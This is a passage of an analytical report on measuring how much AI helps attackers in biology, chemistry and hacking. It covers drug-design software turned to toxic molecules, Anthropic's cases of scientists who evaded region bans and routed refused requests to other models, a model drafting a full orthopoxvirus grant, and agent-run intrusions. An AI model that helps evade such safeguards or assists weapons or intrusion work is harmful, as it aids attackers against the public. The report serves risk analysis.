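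Software may also take over some of the hands-on work. In tests for *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks that combine biology with programming, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and ran a protocol that assembled DNA on a laboratory robot. The participants in Boston could use the same model, but only as a chatbot, and had to do the assembly themselves. Joining DNA is only one step in making a virus, and someone still has to have a robot and know how to set it up. But when a robot does the handling, success depends less on a novice's manual skill and more on the quality of the model's plan.

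## Biology and chemistry experts: toxic-molecule design and the scientists seen using AI

The laboratory trials recruited people with little or no training. In the best-known chemistry prototype, the users were professional drug designers, who were disturbed by how little effort it took to make their own software design poisons.

### 40,000 molecules in six hours

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company, looks for drugs to treat rare and infectious diseases. In 2020, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, it was invited to tell a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons how someone might misuse AI built for drug discovery. Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, decided to try it themselves.

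Their program, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules and scores them on their predicted effects. Normally, predicted toxicity lowers a molecule's score. Urbina and Ekins made it raise the score instead, and steered the search towards substances like VX, a nerve agent. In under six hours, the program produced 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. These included VX, other known chemical weapons, and many new molecules predicted to be more toxic than the known ones.

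Nobody made any of these molecules, as King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) confirms. Urbina and Ekins wondered whether running the program had already crossed an ethical line, so they did not even use the computer to narrow down the list. Their 2022 paper, written with two arms-control specialists, withheld details of the method. The journal's editor and reviewers then cut more details, as Ekins recounts in the slides *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*.

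The experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-design program, but the 40,000 new molecules are only predicted to be toxic. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, makes this distinction and argues that the danger is the redirection. Selecting the highest-scoring molecules tends to favor those whose toxicity the scoring model has overestimated, so some of the most alarming results may be errors.

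The known weapons on the list are the best evidence that the search worked, because the researchers had not given the program VX's exact structure. But an attacker could already have looked those weapons up, so they offered no uplift. Other molecules on the list might have offered some, but they were untested, so their toxicity was uncertain.

### Are ideas the bottleneck?

The data scientist Chris von Csefalvay replied within weeks in *A different shade of grey* (2022), agreeing that the experiment was easy and adding that almost anyone who had done computational drug design already knew it was possible. But von Csefalvay argued that a list of molecules does not bring anyone much closer to a weapon. The models of the time could not reliably predict whether a substance could be made affordably in quantity, and a weapon has to meet practical requirements besides toxicity. Existing nerve agents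 are also lethal enough that there was little reason to want a new one.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past weapons programmes at George Mason University, similarly told Scientific American that what seems possible in theory has repeatedly proved impossible in practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the process. On production, the 2022 paper argued that many companies make chemicals to order and are poorly regulated. The researchers rightly did not test whether such a company would make the molecules, so their experiment covered only the first step, generating candidates.

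### What Aum Shinrikyo could and couldn't do

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is a test of the objection because it tried to make both chemical and biological weapons. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes it as willing to spend millions of dollars on these programmes. The head of the biological programme had studied virology at PhD level, and another senior member was a doctor.

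The cult's biological programme failed completely, with no known human casualties from several attempts between 1990 and 1993 to spread a toxin and a bacterium. Its chemical programme produced the nerve agent sarin, which the cult released in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The two attacks killed 20 people, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). The subway attack alone killed 13 and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

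Neither result depended on new ideas. The cult chose well-known agents, including sarin, which was decades old. A list of 40,000 new molecules would not have helped its biologists, and its chemists made sarin without one. This supports the objection to the 2022 experiment.

AI might still have helped the cult. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led a team that interviewed the group's former leaders for Yuki, Hough and colleagues' *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). Danzig concluded that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel" that the cult's virologist lacked. A program that proposes molecules can't supply that feel, but a language model that explains why an experiment failed might supply part of it. The trial in Boston tried to measure this effect with novices.

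The cult's organisation also held it back. Leaders exaggerated their projects' progress to please the cult's founder, Shoko Asahara. The police were lax, but their occasional interventions frightened the group into shelving its weapons programmes several times. Better technical advice would not have solved either problem, and no uplift trial includes either one.

Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, takes Aum's failure as a sign that biological weapons may be far harder to make than many people had alleged. Asahara, Aum's leader, believed Americans had exaggerated the danger of bioterrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time. Bleek is less reassured than Rosenau, because much of the trouble came from Aum's own bungling, which another group might avoid. Aum most likely never obtained a dangerous strain, and several later steps would probably have stopped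 it anyway. We can't tell from a single case how much of the failure was due to the difficulty of the task and how much to the group's mistakes.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, dispute that hands-on knowledge is much of a barrier. They cite, among others, a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined person can do difficult chemistry, but Danzig was contrasting chemistry with biology. The man is presumably Anders Behring Breivik, who also advocated biological weapons in his manifesto, though Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that he obtained any. Brent and McKelvey's other evidence, past attempts to write down the steps for producing viruses, is more relevant, but most of the novices in Boston failed even though they could look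 up published methods.

### Novices or trained scientists?

People who think trials with novices study the wrong group also usually cite Aum. Bleek counts only two known attempts by non-state actors to make and spread an airborne biological weapon or anthrax: Aum's and the anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001. The FBI attributed the letters to a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who died without being tried. Both attempts therefore seem to have involved people with scientific training.

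AI could also help trained scientists years before it could guide a novice through every step. A trained scientist knows what to ask a model, notices more of its mistakes and can already do the manual work, so the model might need to fill only one or two gaps in knowledge. If AI does help experts first, regulators who wait for a trial to show uplift among novices will get their warning late.

The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. On Righetti's hypothetical figures, about 60,000 biology PhDs and 2.2 million bachelor's graduates could make a virus with AI coaching. If willingness to attack is equally rare in both groups, the graduates would include about 37 times as many capable attackers, though this ratio doesn't account for how much damage each attacker could do.

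Historical cases can't settle the dispute, because the untrained people who wanted such weapons probably made little progress and left no record. The known cases show who was able to make a serious attempt, and AI might change who is able to.

The person who wants an attack also need not be the person with the skill to carry it out, though both sides tend to assume they are the same. Aum's leader, Asahara, had practised acupuncture and massage, and the cult's scientists worked for him. An organisation like this needs to recruit or persuade only a few experts, so counting only experts who are violent on their own initiative underestimates the danger from trained people. AI could reduce the need to recruit experts, which would help the organisation even if none of its scientists gained anything from it.

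A laboratory trial with trained scientists would help, but they are harder to compare than novices because their experience varies so much, from recent graduates to senior virologists. One solution is to have each scientist do two similar harmless tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order, and then compare that person's two results. The trial would not measure motive, but it would show whether AI makes experienced people faster or more successful.

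### Five research projects that used Claude

Anthropic's September 2026 report contains some evidence about trained users. It describes five biological cases, all involving working scientists, in which the users had got around the company's ban on access from certain regions. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries. The company believes it was the first firm to publish evidence of possible misuse of its own platform for biological weapons.

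| Research | Who used Claude | What they used it for | Effect of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity | Virologists, through an unauthorised platform, for work planned at a military institute | A grant application, and later the editing of research papers | Blocked the grant requests, but not the later editing |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | A researcher at a credible institution | Literature, study design, data analysis, choosing experiments, editing | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
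| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | A reseller's customer, for a state-associated laboratory | A complete grant application | None, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus |
| Venom molecules | A researcher in a state-supported programme | A catalogue of molecules and software to design new ones | Little |
| Toxins and a protein from a haemorrhagic-fever virus | A researcher in a national programme | Redesigning the molecules by computer and writing progress reports | Little |

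Most of this help was with planning, analysis and writing. The orthopoxvirus application took about an hour with Claude Opus 5, which drafted everything from the central hypothesis to the statistics and contingency plans. Scientists often spend weeks on an application, so Claude may have saved a lot of time. But an application produces results only if somebody funds it and a laboratory does the work, and the case doesn't show whether Claude's version was better than what the scientist would have written alone.

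Anthropic explicitly rated the uplift only in the bird-flu case, where it judged it "limited" and described it as mainly clerical help with data analysis, ideas and study design. "Clerical" seems too modest a word for designing studies, which is a large part of a scientist's job. Across all its cases of this kind, Anthropic saw help ranging from organising documents to real acceleration of research. It does not regard these cases as evidence of an imminent threat caused by Claude.

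These scientists apparently already had what Aum's biologists lacked. The orthopoxvirus application described access to high-containment facilities, and the bird-flu group probably had physical samples of the virus. AI saved them labour in work they could already do, much as it did for the state-sponsored hackers of GTG-1002. We can't learn from these cases what AI would do for a group with money and motive but without the skill.

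### How safeguards change what we see

The bird-flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, using only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's stronger models came with classifiers that screen conversations and block high-risk biology, which would have stopped the work. The company estimates that one of its more capable models would have given substantially more uplift. The limited uplift in this case came from weaker models, so it doesn't show the most that AI could have done for this person in 2026.

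The other cases are distorted too. In the chikungunya case, the platform's developers had a competitor's model handle requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic could see what Claude had blocked but not what the other model answered, so the scientists' total uplift from AI could be much larger than their uplift from Claude. The operator returned within days of being banned, and the research continued. The safeguards clearly limited what Claude contributed, but there is no sign that they slowed the project.

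Safeguards also affect which people appear in the evidence. Anthropic designed its classifier mainly to stop novices from getting help with known biological weapons. A novice who asks openly will probably be refused and then give up or go elsewhere, without becoming a case study. The absence of novices from the five cases is therefore weak evidence that novices aren't trying. By contrast, Claude's help is visible in the venom and toxin projects partly because the classifier was never meant to block that kind of research.

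Conversely, the Boston trial gave inexperienced users capable models with the safety filters turned off. Neither the trial nor the five cases show what a skilled scientist could do with a strong, unrestricted model, the combination that matters most for the worst outcomes.

### What the prototype and the trials anticipated

The 2022 experiment identified the right type of user. It drew attention to ordinary drug-discovery scientists, whose tools could serve a harmful purpose, and four years later all five of Anthropic's cases involved professional scientists. The venom project is the closest match. Its stated goal was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but its catalogue also covered molecules that act on targets linked to paralysis, so someone could have used the same software to design harmful compounds. Anthropic did not report that anyone had.

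The prototype was a poorer guide to what the scientists wanted from AI. It focused on inventing molecules, and only the venom and toxin projects involved anything similar. The three virus projects used a general-purpose language model for daily research work, a use that hardly anyone was discussing as a danger in early 2022. The most dramatic prediction, of new chemical weapons, has so far been borne out least. Anthropic's report covers seven areas of harm, and chemical weapons aren't among them. That is one company's experience, but it is what the critics in 2022 would have expected.

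The prototype had a large effect on policy discussions. In the slides, Ekins lists a briefing for White House officials, several talks to arms-control bodies and a phone call from the FBI, and also asks whether the work should have been done at all. The experiment usefully alerted scientists and officials to a possibility that specialists had apparently taken for granted, but it gave no evidence of how likely that possibility was.

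This pattern could not have been predicted from the novice trials, because they did not include scientists. One of their results is consistent with it, though: AI helped novices far more with computer tasks than with laboratory work, and all the help seen in the five cases was with computer work.

### Who counts as an adversary?

Measuring an attacker's uplift requires knowing who is an attacker. Anthropic writes of the scientists in its cases, "We do not assert that they intended harm." Research that makes a virus more dangerous can help others recognise a natural outbreak early or develop a vaccine, but the same results could help someone build a weapon.

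Others described the cases less carefully. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who had read the report before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. Volz's New York Times article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, quotes him alongside Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, who said of the chikungunya project, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* said that researchers had used the models to develop biological weapons, which Anthropic had not claimed.

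All five of Anthropic's cases involve people who evaded the company's rules to do research with possible military uses, but none involves anyone known to intend harm. An estimate of how much AI helps adversaries in biology could therefore be zero or substantial, depending on whether "adversary" requires known intent to harm.

Hiding one's location is weak evidence of harmful intent, because a scientist in a blocked country has to do it to use Claude for anything, including cancer research. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, and most were ordinary civilian science. Secrecy about the research itself is more suspicious. The scientist in the toxin case told Claude to keep the descriptions of the toxin and the viral protein vague in progress reports. This could have an innocent explanation, such as commercial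 or academic rivalry, though that is less plausible in a state programme.

Asking the scientists might not help either, because some may not know what their research is for. Anthropic makes this argument about some of its users, citing the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme, which employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Such a researcher would pass any test of intent and still give a weapons programme whatever uplift they got from AI.

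Anthropic's answer is to offer its most capable biological tools only to scientists it has vetted. Weber also wants access limited to trusted researchers. Vetting users avoids having to guess the purpose of every request, but somebody still has to choose which institutions and countries to trust. In Ortutay's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, objects that companies are making such value judgments for whole societies without democratic oversight.

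## How far reports of real misuse can serve as the yardstick

A lack of observed attacks like a prototype's suggests a false alarm only if somebody would have noticed such attacks. The record of real misuse can also make a mistaken prototype look correct. In Tech Monitor, David Sancho of the security company Trend Micro urged readers to prefer evidence to hype about AI attacks, but his examples of attackers experimenting with AI included PromptLock, the New York University prototype.

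### Who gets caught

AI companies can see misuse only on their own services. They miss attackers who run open-weight models privately, and they see only part of the work of attackers who use several companies' models. Their reports therefore undercount the attackers who use AI and often understate how much AI helped those they include.

The missing attackers probably also differ from those who get caught. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that the Chinese state-sponsored group GTG-1002 used Claude when it could have used a private model out of an American company's sight. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, she suggests that the hackers wanted to be seen. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities, gave a simpler explanation at a U.S. House hearing in December 2025, saying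 the group had probably chosen Claude for its coding and agentic abilities. Sancho similarly notes that open models tend to be less capable and take more expertise to run.

Carelessness also makes attackers easier to investigate. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates that Anthropic caught had exposed the address of a server used in the attacks and the access keys for several Telegram bots. The known cases therefore probably make attackers in general look less careful than they are. The effect on estimates of uplift is harder to predict, because attackers who haven't been caught may be more skilled but get less help from the models they use.

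Goldstein and Sastry pointed out in 2024 that no third party had verified whether AI companies catch particular kinds of misuse. They warned that collecting more cases can make the bias worse if the hidden cases differ from the public ones. For example, an analyst with files on 1,000 careless hackers instead of 100 will be more confident about how hackers use AI without knowing any more about careful hackers.

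### The cases that companies publish

Companies choose which of the attackers they catch to write about. Anthropic said the cases in its September 2026 report were "the most notable and novel" it had identified and were not typical. This selection exaggerates what an average misuser gets from AI. It can also hide how quickly a technique spreads, because a case is no longer novel once other groups have used the same technique.

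Anthropic found that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted GTG-1002's way of working. This shows that different kinds of attackers use the technique, but not how many do. The finding would be true even if only one spy, one criminal and one hacktivist had adopted it. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) noted that the company gave no broader figures on the scale of misuse. To estimate how common the technique is, outsiders would need to know how many accounts the company examined, how it chose them and how many used it.

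### More misuse or better detection?

Counts over several years would still be hard to interpret. Suppose a company bans 100 accounts for malicious hacking in one year and 200 in the next. The table gives three hypothetical explanations for the increase.

| | Malicious accounts | Share the company detects | Accounts banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Second year, if misuse doubled | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
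| Second year, if detection doubled | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Second year, if misuse fell while detection improved | 800 | 25% | 200 |

The number of bans is the same in all three versions of the second year, even though misuse doubled in one and fell by a fifth in another. Companies generally try to improve their monitoring, so a rising count will tend to exaggerate growth. But if attackers learn to hide faster than companies learn to find them, the count will understate growth.

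Percentages have the same problem. If a company gets better at recognising intruders who are already inside a network, those intruders will hold a larger share of the accounts it bans, even if attackers haven't changed their behaviour.

Tips from outside investigators could help separate the explanations. Suppose police and researchers trace 40 attackers to accounts with the company without using its findings, and the company had already banned ten of them. This would suggest that it detects about a quarter of malicious accounts. The estimate would probably be too high, because outsiders also find careless attackers more easily, but repeating it each year would give some idea of whether detection was improving. The company would have to record which cases it had found before each tip arrived.

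### What the attacker would have done without AI

Even a complete list of attackers would not reveal their uplift from AI, because it would not show what they could have done without it. In written testimony for the House hearing, Graham gave a "preliminary estimate" that Claude had let one operator do the work of a ten-person team. Anthropic's Jacob Klein had given CyberScoop a similar figure.

Graham supported the estimate by noting that Claude automated 80% to 90% of the campaign's tasks. If one person did the rest and every task took equally long, the whole job would have needed five to ten people, so ten is at the top of the range. The estimate also leaves out the work of building the software that directed Claude, which Klein called the hardest part of the system.

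The more serious difficulty is that hackers without AI also automate some of their work. After Anthropic disclosed the campaign, Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated and which "could have been done with standard tooling". If ordinary scanners and scripts could have done half of Claude's work, the uplift was much smaller than the automation figure suggests.

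When a report doesn't show what attackers would have done without AI, people usually overestimate uplift because they credit AI with everything it did. They can also underestimate it. If the group would have attacked only five organisations without AI instead of about 30, counting the labour saved per target would miss the extra 25.

Companies that investigate break-ins for victims see the damage directly, but they too have to guess how much AI contributed. Digitalisation World's *Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) summarises more than 750 incidents handled by Unit 42, the research and incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It reports that the time attackers needed to steal data fell from five hours to about 72 minutes, and suggests that AI may be contributing. Better conventional tools, more practised criminals or smaller thefts could also explain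 the drop.

The Russian-linked site DC Weekly is a rare exception, because researchers had its articles from before and after it adopted AI. Investigators could make similar comparisons for hacking groups they were tracking before those groups began using AI, though they would still have to rule out other changes that could explain any difference.

### The dispute over the November 2025 espionage report

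Anthropic called GTG-1002's campaign a "fundamental shift", but its report did not include indicators of compromise. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that these are traces such as the tools and computers that attackers used. Other organisations can search for these traces to find out whether the same attackers hit them, so leaving them out made the report hard to check and less useful to defenders.

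Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, made this complaint and added that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the report "marketing guff". The news site BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information but got no answer, according to the copy of its article in the AI Incident Database.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others. Graham later testified that the recipients included other leading AI companies. This let some outsiders check the claims, but it did not make their findings public.

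Beaumont was right about the techniques. Graham told Congress that the campaign had used no fundamentally new ones and that most of the attempted break-ins had failed. But familiar techniques don't rule out uplift, since an attacker who automates them can try more targets with fewer people.

Some of the exaggeration came from a news outlet and a member of Congress. CyberScoop wrote that Anthropic claimed the hackers had breached at least 30 organisations, but the company had said they targeted about 30 and breached a handful. At the hearing, Representative Josh Brecheen said complex campaigns could now run with "little to no human interaction", although people had reviewed Claude's work at several stages of this campaign.

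Later cases support Anthropic's central claim that agents can do much of the work of an intrusion. Its September 2026 report describes several more such intrusions, this time with indicators, and Taiwan's government confirmed a nearly autonomous attack on its own systems. Critics who dismissed the idea as hype now look wrong. Those who asked for evidence about the original campaign are still right to ask, because similar attacks in 2026 can't confirm that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work in the 2025 campaign or that the Chinese state sponsored it.

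Graham based the attribution on the network the hackers used to hide, their choice of targets, and habits such as keeping Chinese office hours and taking Chinese holidays. Working hours can suggest where hackers live, but not who employs them. Klein said there was further evidence he could not disclose.

MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used public catalogue of attackers' methods, also has an entry for the campaign, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*. Almost all of the techniques listed there cite one source, Anthropic's report, so the entry is not independent confirmation of that report.

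### The withdrawn ransomware paper

A few months before the espionage report, a much larger claim circulated with much weaker evidence. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management and the company Safe Security, stated that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024.

The researchers had records of 2,811 attacks and attributed 2,272 of them (80.83%) to "AI-enabled" groups. The 2,272 is exactly the total for the eight groups they list. They counted every attack by a group they had labelled as a user of AI, whether or not anyone had seen AI in that attack. The sources they cite beside the count also poorly support most of the labels.

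| Groups | Attacks counted | Source cited beside the count |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV/BlackCat, BlackBasta | 1,707 | CISA's overviews of the groups |
| Akira | 314 | A web page warning of AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| Cactus, DragonForce | 177 | Security companies' accounts of particular attacks |
| FunkSec | 74 | A security company's article about the group's use of AI |

The source for Akira is a forecast about 2025, but the attacks took place earlier. The source for FunkSec is the most relevant, and Sancho also mentions that researchers thought the group had probably used AI to develop its malware. Counting only FunkSec's attacks would reduce the share from 81% to 2.6%. The drop shows how much the result depends on a few labels, though 2.6% isn't a reliable estimate either, because other groups may have used AI without anyone noticing.

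The trade press repeated the claim before specialists challenged it. Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had powered the 2,272 attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". Beaumont, who monitors many of the groups, then called the paper "almost complete nonsense", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). He objected that it gave no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware group as using AI. The paper also gives WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks.

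MIT Sloan removed the paper and posted a note that it was being updated. Michael Siegel, one of its authors, said that its main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it" and that companies could prepare. These are much more modest claims than the paper's subtitle, *When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven*.

The error could easily have distorted judgements about prototypes. Anyone who compared the New York University ransomware with the 80% figure would have thought the researchers were demonstrating something criminals were already doing on a huge scale.

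### Commercial and political interests

Two of the paper's four authors worked for Safe Security, and the paper urged executives to use AI in managing cyber risk. Security companies have a reason to make AI attacks sound common, though this doesn't prove commercial interests affected the count. Andy Piazza, who directs threat intelligence at Unit 42, has acknowledged that market demand for "AI impact" is driving a hype cycle.

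AI companies have interests on both sides. Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, reports accusations that they generate panic to show how powerful their models are. They also have political aims. When Graham testified about Chinese hackers, he also argued for restricting China's access to advanced AI chips, which would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

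Publishing misuse can also embarrass a company. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, complained that some coverage would blame Claude for attacks without mentioning that the public knew about them only because Anthropic had investigated. He warned that unless somebody encourages or requires companies to share such findings, "they'll stop". Commercial interests may make individual cases sound more dramatic while reducing the number that companies publish. A company that reports no misuse may have very little, monitor poorly, or prefer to keep quiet.

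### Independent checks

Agreement between companies is useful when each has its own evidence. In July 2026, Microsoft published an investigation of spies who had tampered with hotel Wi-Fi to put malware on guests' devices. Anthropic described the same operation in September. Martin reports that Microsoft had linked it to part of Midnight Blizzard, the Russian group Anthropic also named. This agreement makes it much more likely that the attacks happened and that the attribution is right, although Anthropic's attribution partly relied on earlier public reports. Microsoft's evidence is less helpful for estimating Claude's contribution, because only Anthropic could see the spies' requests to Claude.

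Incident responders can check whether suspicious software ever reached a victim. Unit 42 examined 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and found only 12 on its customers' computers. The rest, about 97%, were prototypes, security tests or researchers' submissions that had never reached a real target. This confirms that public malware collections greatly exaggerate how much AI malware criminals use.

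The count may still be too low. Unit 42 sees only its own customers, and according to SecurityWeek's *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*, it searched for the files' hashes. A hash is a digital fingerprint that normally changes whenever the file does, so the search could miss malware that attackers had rebuilt for each victim, as the agents in the hotel Wi-Fi operation could do. The search would also miss attacks in which an agent used ordinary hacking tools.

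Court records could fill more of the gaps. Police who seize a suspect's computer may find conversations with several companies' models, files from open-weight models, and records of what the crime earned. Prosecutors can also question accomplices about how they worked before they had AI. This evidence usually arrives late and covers only people the police have caught, but it can explain failures that an AI company would never see. Richard Danzig's team, for example, learned from Aum Shinrikyo's former leaders where the cult's scientists had struggled. Journalists can sometimes get similar evidence earlier, from interviews or leaked chat logs.

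### What observation can settle

A well-documented case can establish that an attack happened and what the attacker used AI for. One such case is enough to confirm that a prototype's method works outside the laboratory and that attackers had started using it by the time of the attack. But estimating how common the method is also requires knowing what share of attackers get caught, and estimating the uplift requires knowing what the attackers could have done with other tools.

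A lack of reported cases is better evidence against a prototype that implied a wave of ransomware than against one that implied more effective covert persuasion, because ransomware is more visible. Its victims know that they have lost their files, so incident responders would eventually see a large increase in attacks even if nobody recognised AI's part in it. An AI persona that quietly wins over a few hundred people might never appear in any record. The same is true of a state laboratory that runs an open-weight model on its own computers.

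## Turning a prototype's result into a risk estimate

An AI company has to decide whether a model is safe to release before anyone has had the chance to misuse it. Its evidence is usually a test result, such as a working prototype or a score on a set of hacking tasks. Researchers have proposed several ways to combine such results with evidence about attackers and victims to estimate how much harm to expect. Most of this work concerns cyberattacks, because past incidents provide at least some data.

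### What capability tests leave out

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that researchers too often treat a model's success at a hacking task as direct evidence of risk. Risk assessment normally involves identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur, and estimating its consequences. A capability test identifies the hazard and gives some idea of how reliably a model could produce it. It doesn't show whether attackers would use the model that way, or how much damage they would do.

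To judge whether attackers will adopt a technique, Lukošiūtė and Swanda ask whether AI makes it cheaper, reduces the skill it requires, helps attackers avoid defences or lets them reach many victims at once. To judge the impact, they consider how capable and destructive the likely users are, whether the attack is new, and whether AI lets more people carry it out.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda use phishing to show why this matters. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and could write fluent emails, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing in 2023. An industry group saw phishing drop suddenly after March 2023, and attributed this to the closure of a service that gave away web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not the bottleneck, though they acknowledge that slow adoption could also explain the figures. Scammers may also have sent the same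 number of emails with less work, which would still be uplift.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's own test shows how far a capability score and a risk rating can differ. They wrote 100 technical questions that an intruder might ask a chatbot, phrased so that the purpose wasn't obvious. Three leading models of the time answered at least 90% of them, with accuracy ranging from 33% to 55%. The researchers still rated the risk as only moderate, because users needed prior technical knowledge and the chatbot mainly sped up familiar techniques.

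That rating was reasonable for chatbots, but within months criminals were using agents that did much of the work themselves. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had partly anticipated this, writing that AI might soon automate the work that follows a ransomware break-in and save a lot of labour. The New York University prototype automated that work later that year.

Some researchers would object that broad testing is needed as an early warning because nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become dangerous. Lukošiūtė and Swanda reply that researchers can't build defences against everything and have to set priorities. Researchers can address both concerns by running simple tests on many techniques and building prototypes, which take more work, only for those that attackers have reason to adopt. A bigger weakness of the framework is that it doesn't specify how to weight each factor, so two analysts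 could agree on every factor and still give different ratings.

### Google DeepMind's search for costly steps

In Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that many advanced attacks are rare because some of their steps take a lot of time or expertise. AI is therefore most dangerous where it makes those steps much faster or easier.

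One method starts with a set of typical attack chains. Researchers drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of other incidents, and chose types of attack that were common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI. To find the bottlenecks in each chain, they consider how much time, labour and knowledge each step takes, and how hard it is to repeat against many targets. They then design tests of whether AI makes those steps easier, and combine the results into a score for the model.

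When the researchers tried this on an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model solved 12 of 50 challenges and none of the 12 hardest. They concluded that it couldn't significantly help with high-impact attacks. That conclusion is now out of date, since agents have carried out most of the work in several real intrusions. Their findings on avoiding detection have held up better. The model did best at this skill, solving 40% of those challenges compared with about 6% of those on exploiting flaws, and the researchers warned that existing tests neglected it. Avoiding detection has since been a common use of AI among the hackers whose accounts Anthropic banned.

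The framework can also show how little a striking result may save an attacker. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports that the DeepMind researchers count any step that takes at least 10% of an attack's resources as a bottleneck. If AI eliminates the resources needed for a step that takes exactly 10%, the whole attack needs only 10% fewer resources, whereas halving those needed for a step that takes 60% reduces the total by 30%.

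This arithmetic matters for companies' safety thresholds, some of which also refer to cost. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) cites the AI company Magic, which set its threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost of attacks, and an early OpenAI framework, which proposed a more than twofold increase in productivity on key hacking tasks. A model could pass OpenAI's threshold on a task that makes up a tenth of an attack and save the attacker little more than 5% overall. It would pass Magic's only if it removed 90% of the attack's cost, which usually means making nearly every step cheaper.

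A cost estimate still doesn't show how many more attacks criminals would launch if attacks cost less, or how much harm those attacks would do. DeepMind's published results are also mainly success rates on the challenges, which don't translate directly into hours or dollars saved.

### Estimating every factor with experts

The nine SaferAI risk models from December 2025 are meant to cover the whole path from an AI model's capabilities to yearly losses. Murray and colleagues first choose a scenario, which specifies a type of attacker, target and attack. They estimate the baseline without AI, then ask experts how AI of a given ability would change each of the four quantities that determine the harm.

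In one scenario, a ransomware group of about ten people attacks small companies through flaws in their websites. The baseline comes from past cases, official statistics and security companies' data. To estimate the chance of success, the researchers divide the attack into steps, estimate the chance of each step given that the previous one worked, and multiply the results. For example, four steps that each succeed 80% of the time give an overall chance of about 41%. A security expert reviews the estimate. To test this review, the researchers gave one expert 12 probabilities after secretly falsifying three, and the expert objected to all three.

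Researchers then use benchmarks to link AI's abilities to each factor. Experts are shown a hacking task and estimate what the factor would be if this were the hardest task the AI could reliably do. For the small-company scenario, Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert made about 50 estimates, giving a best guess, a plausible range and a level of confidence for each, then discussed them with the others and revised them. A computer repeatedly draws values from these ranges and multiplies them to produce a range of possible yearly losses.

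The experts' wide disagreement about the numbers of attackers and attempts and the harm from each success grew with the ability of the imagined AI, whereas their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Their discussion helps explain why:

| Factor | Reasons to expect more uplift | Reasons to expect less |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Newcomers could adapt old ransomware code that is already public | The hardest part is joining an established gang, and LockBit asked recruits for a deposit of one bitcoin |
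| Attempts per attacker | AI could do the slowest technical work | More attacks might attract unwanted attention |
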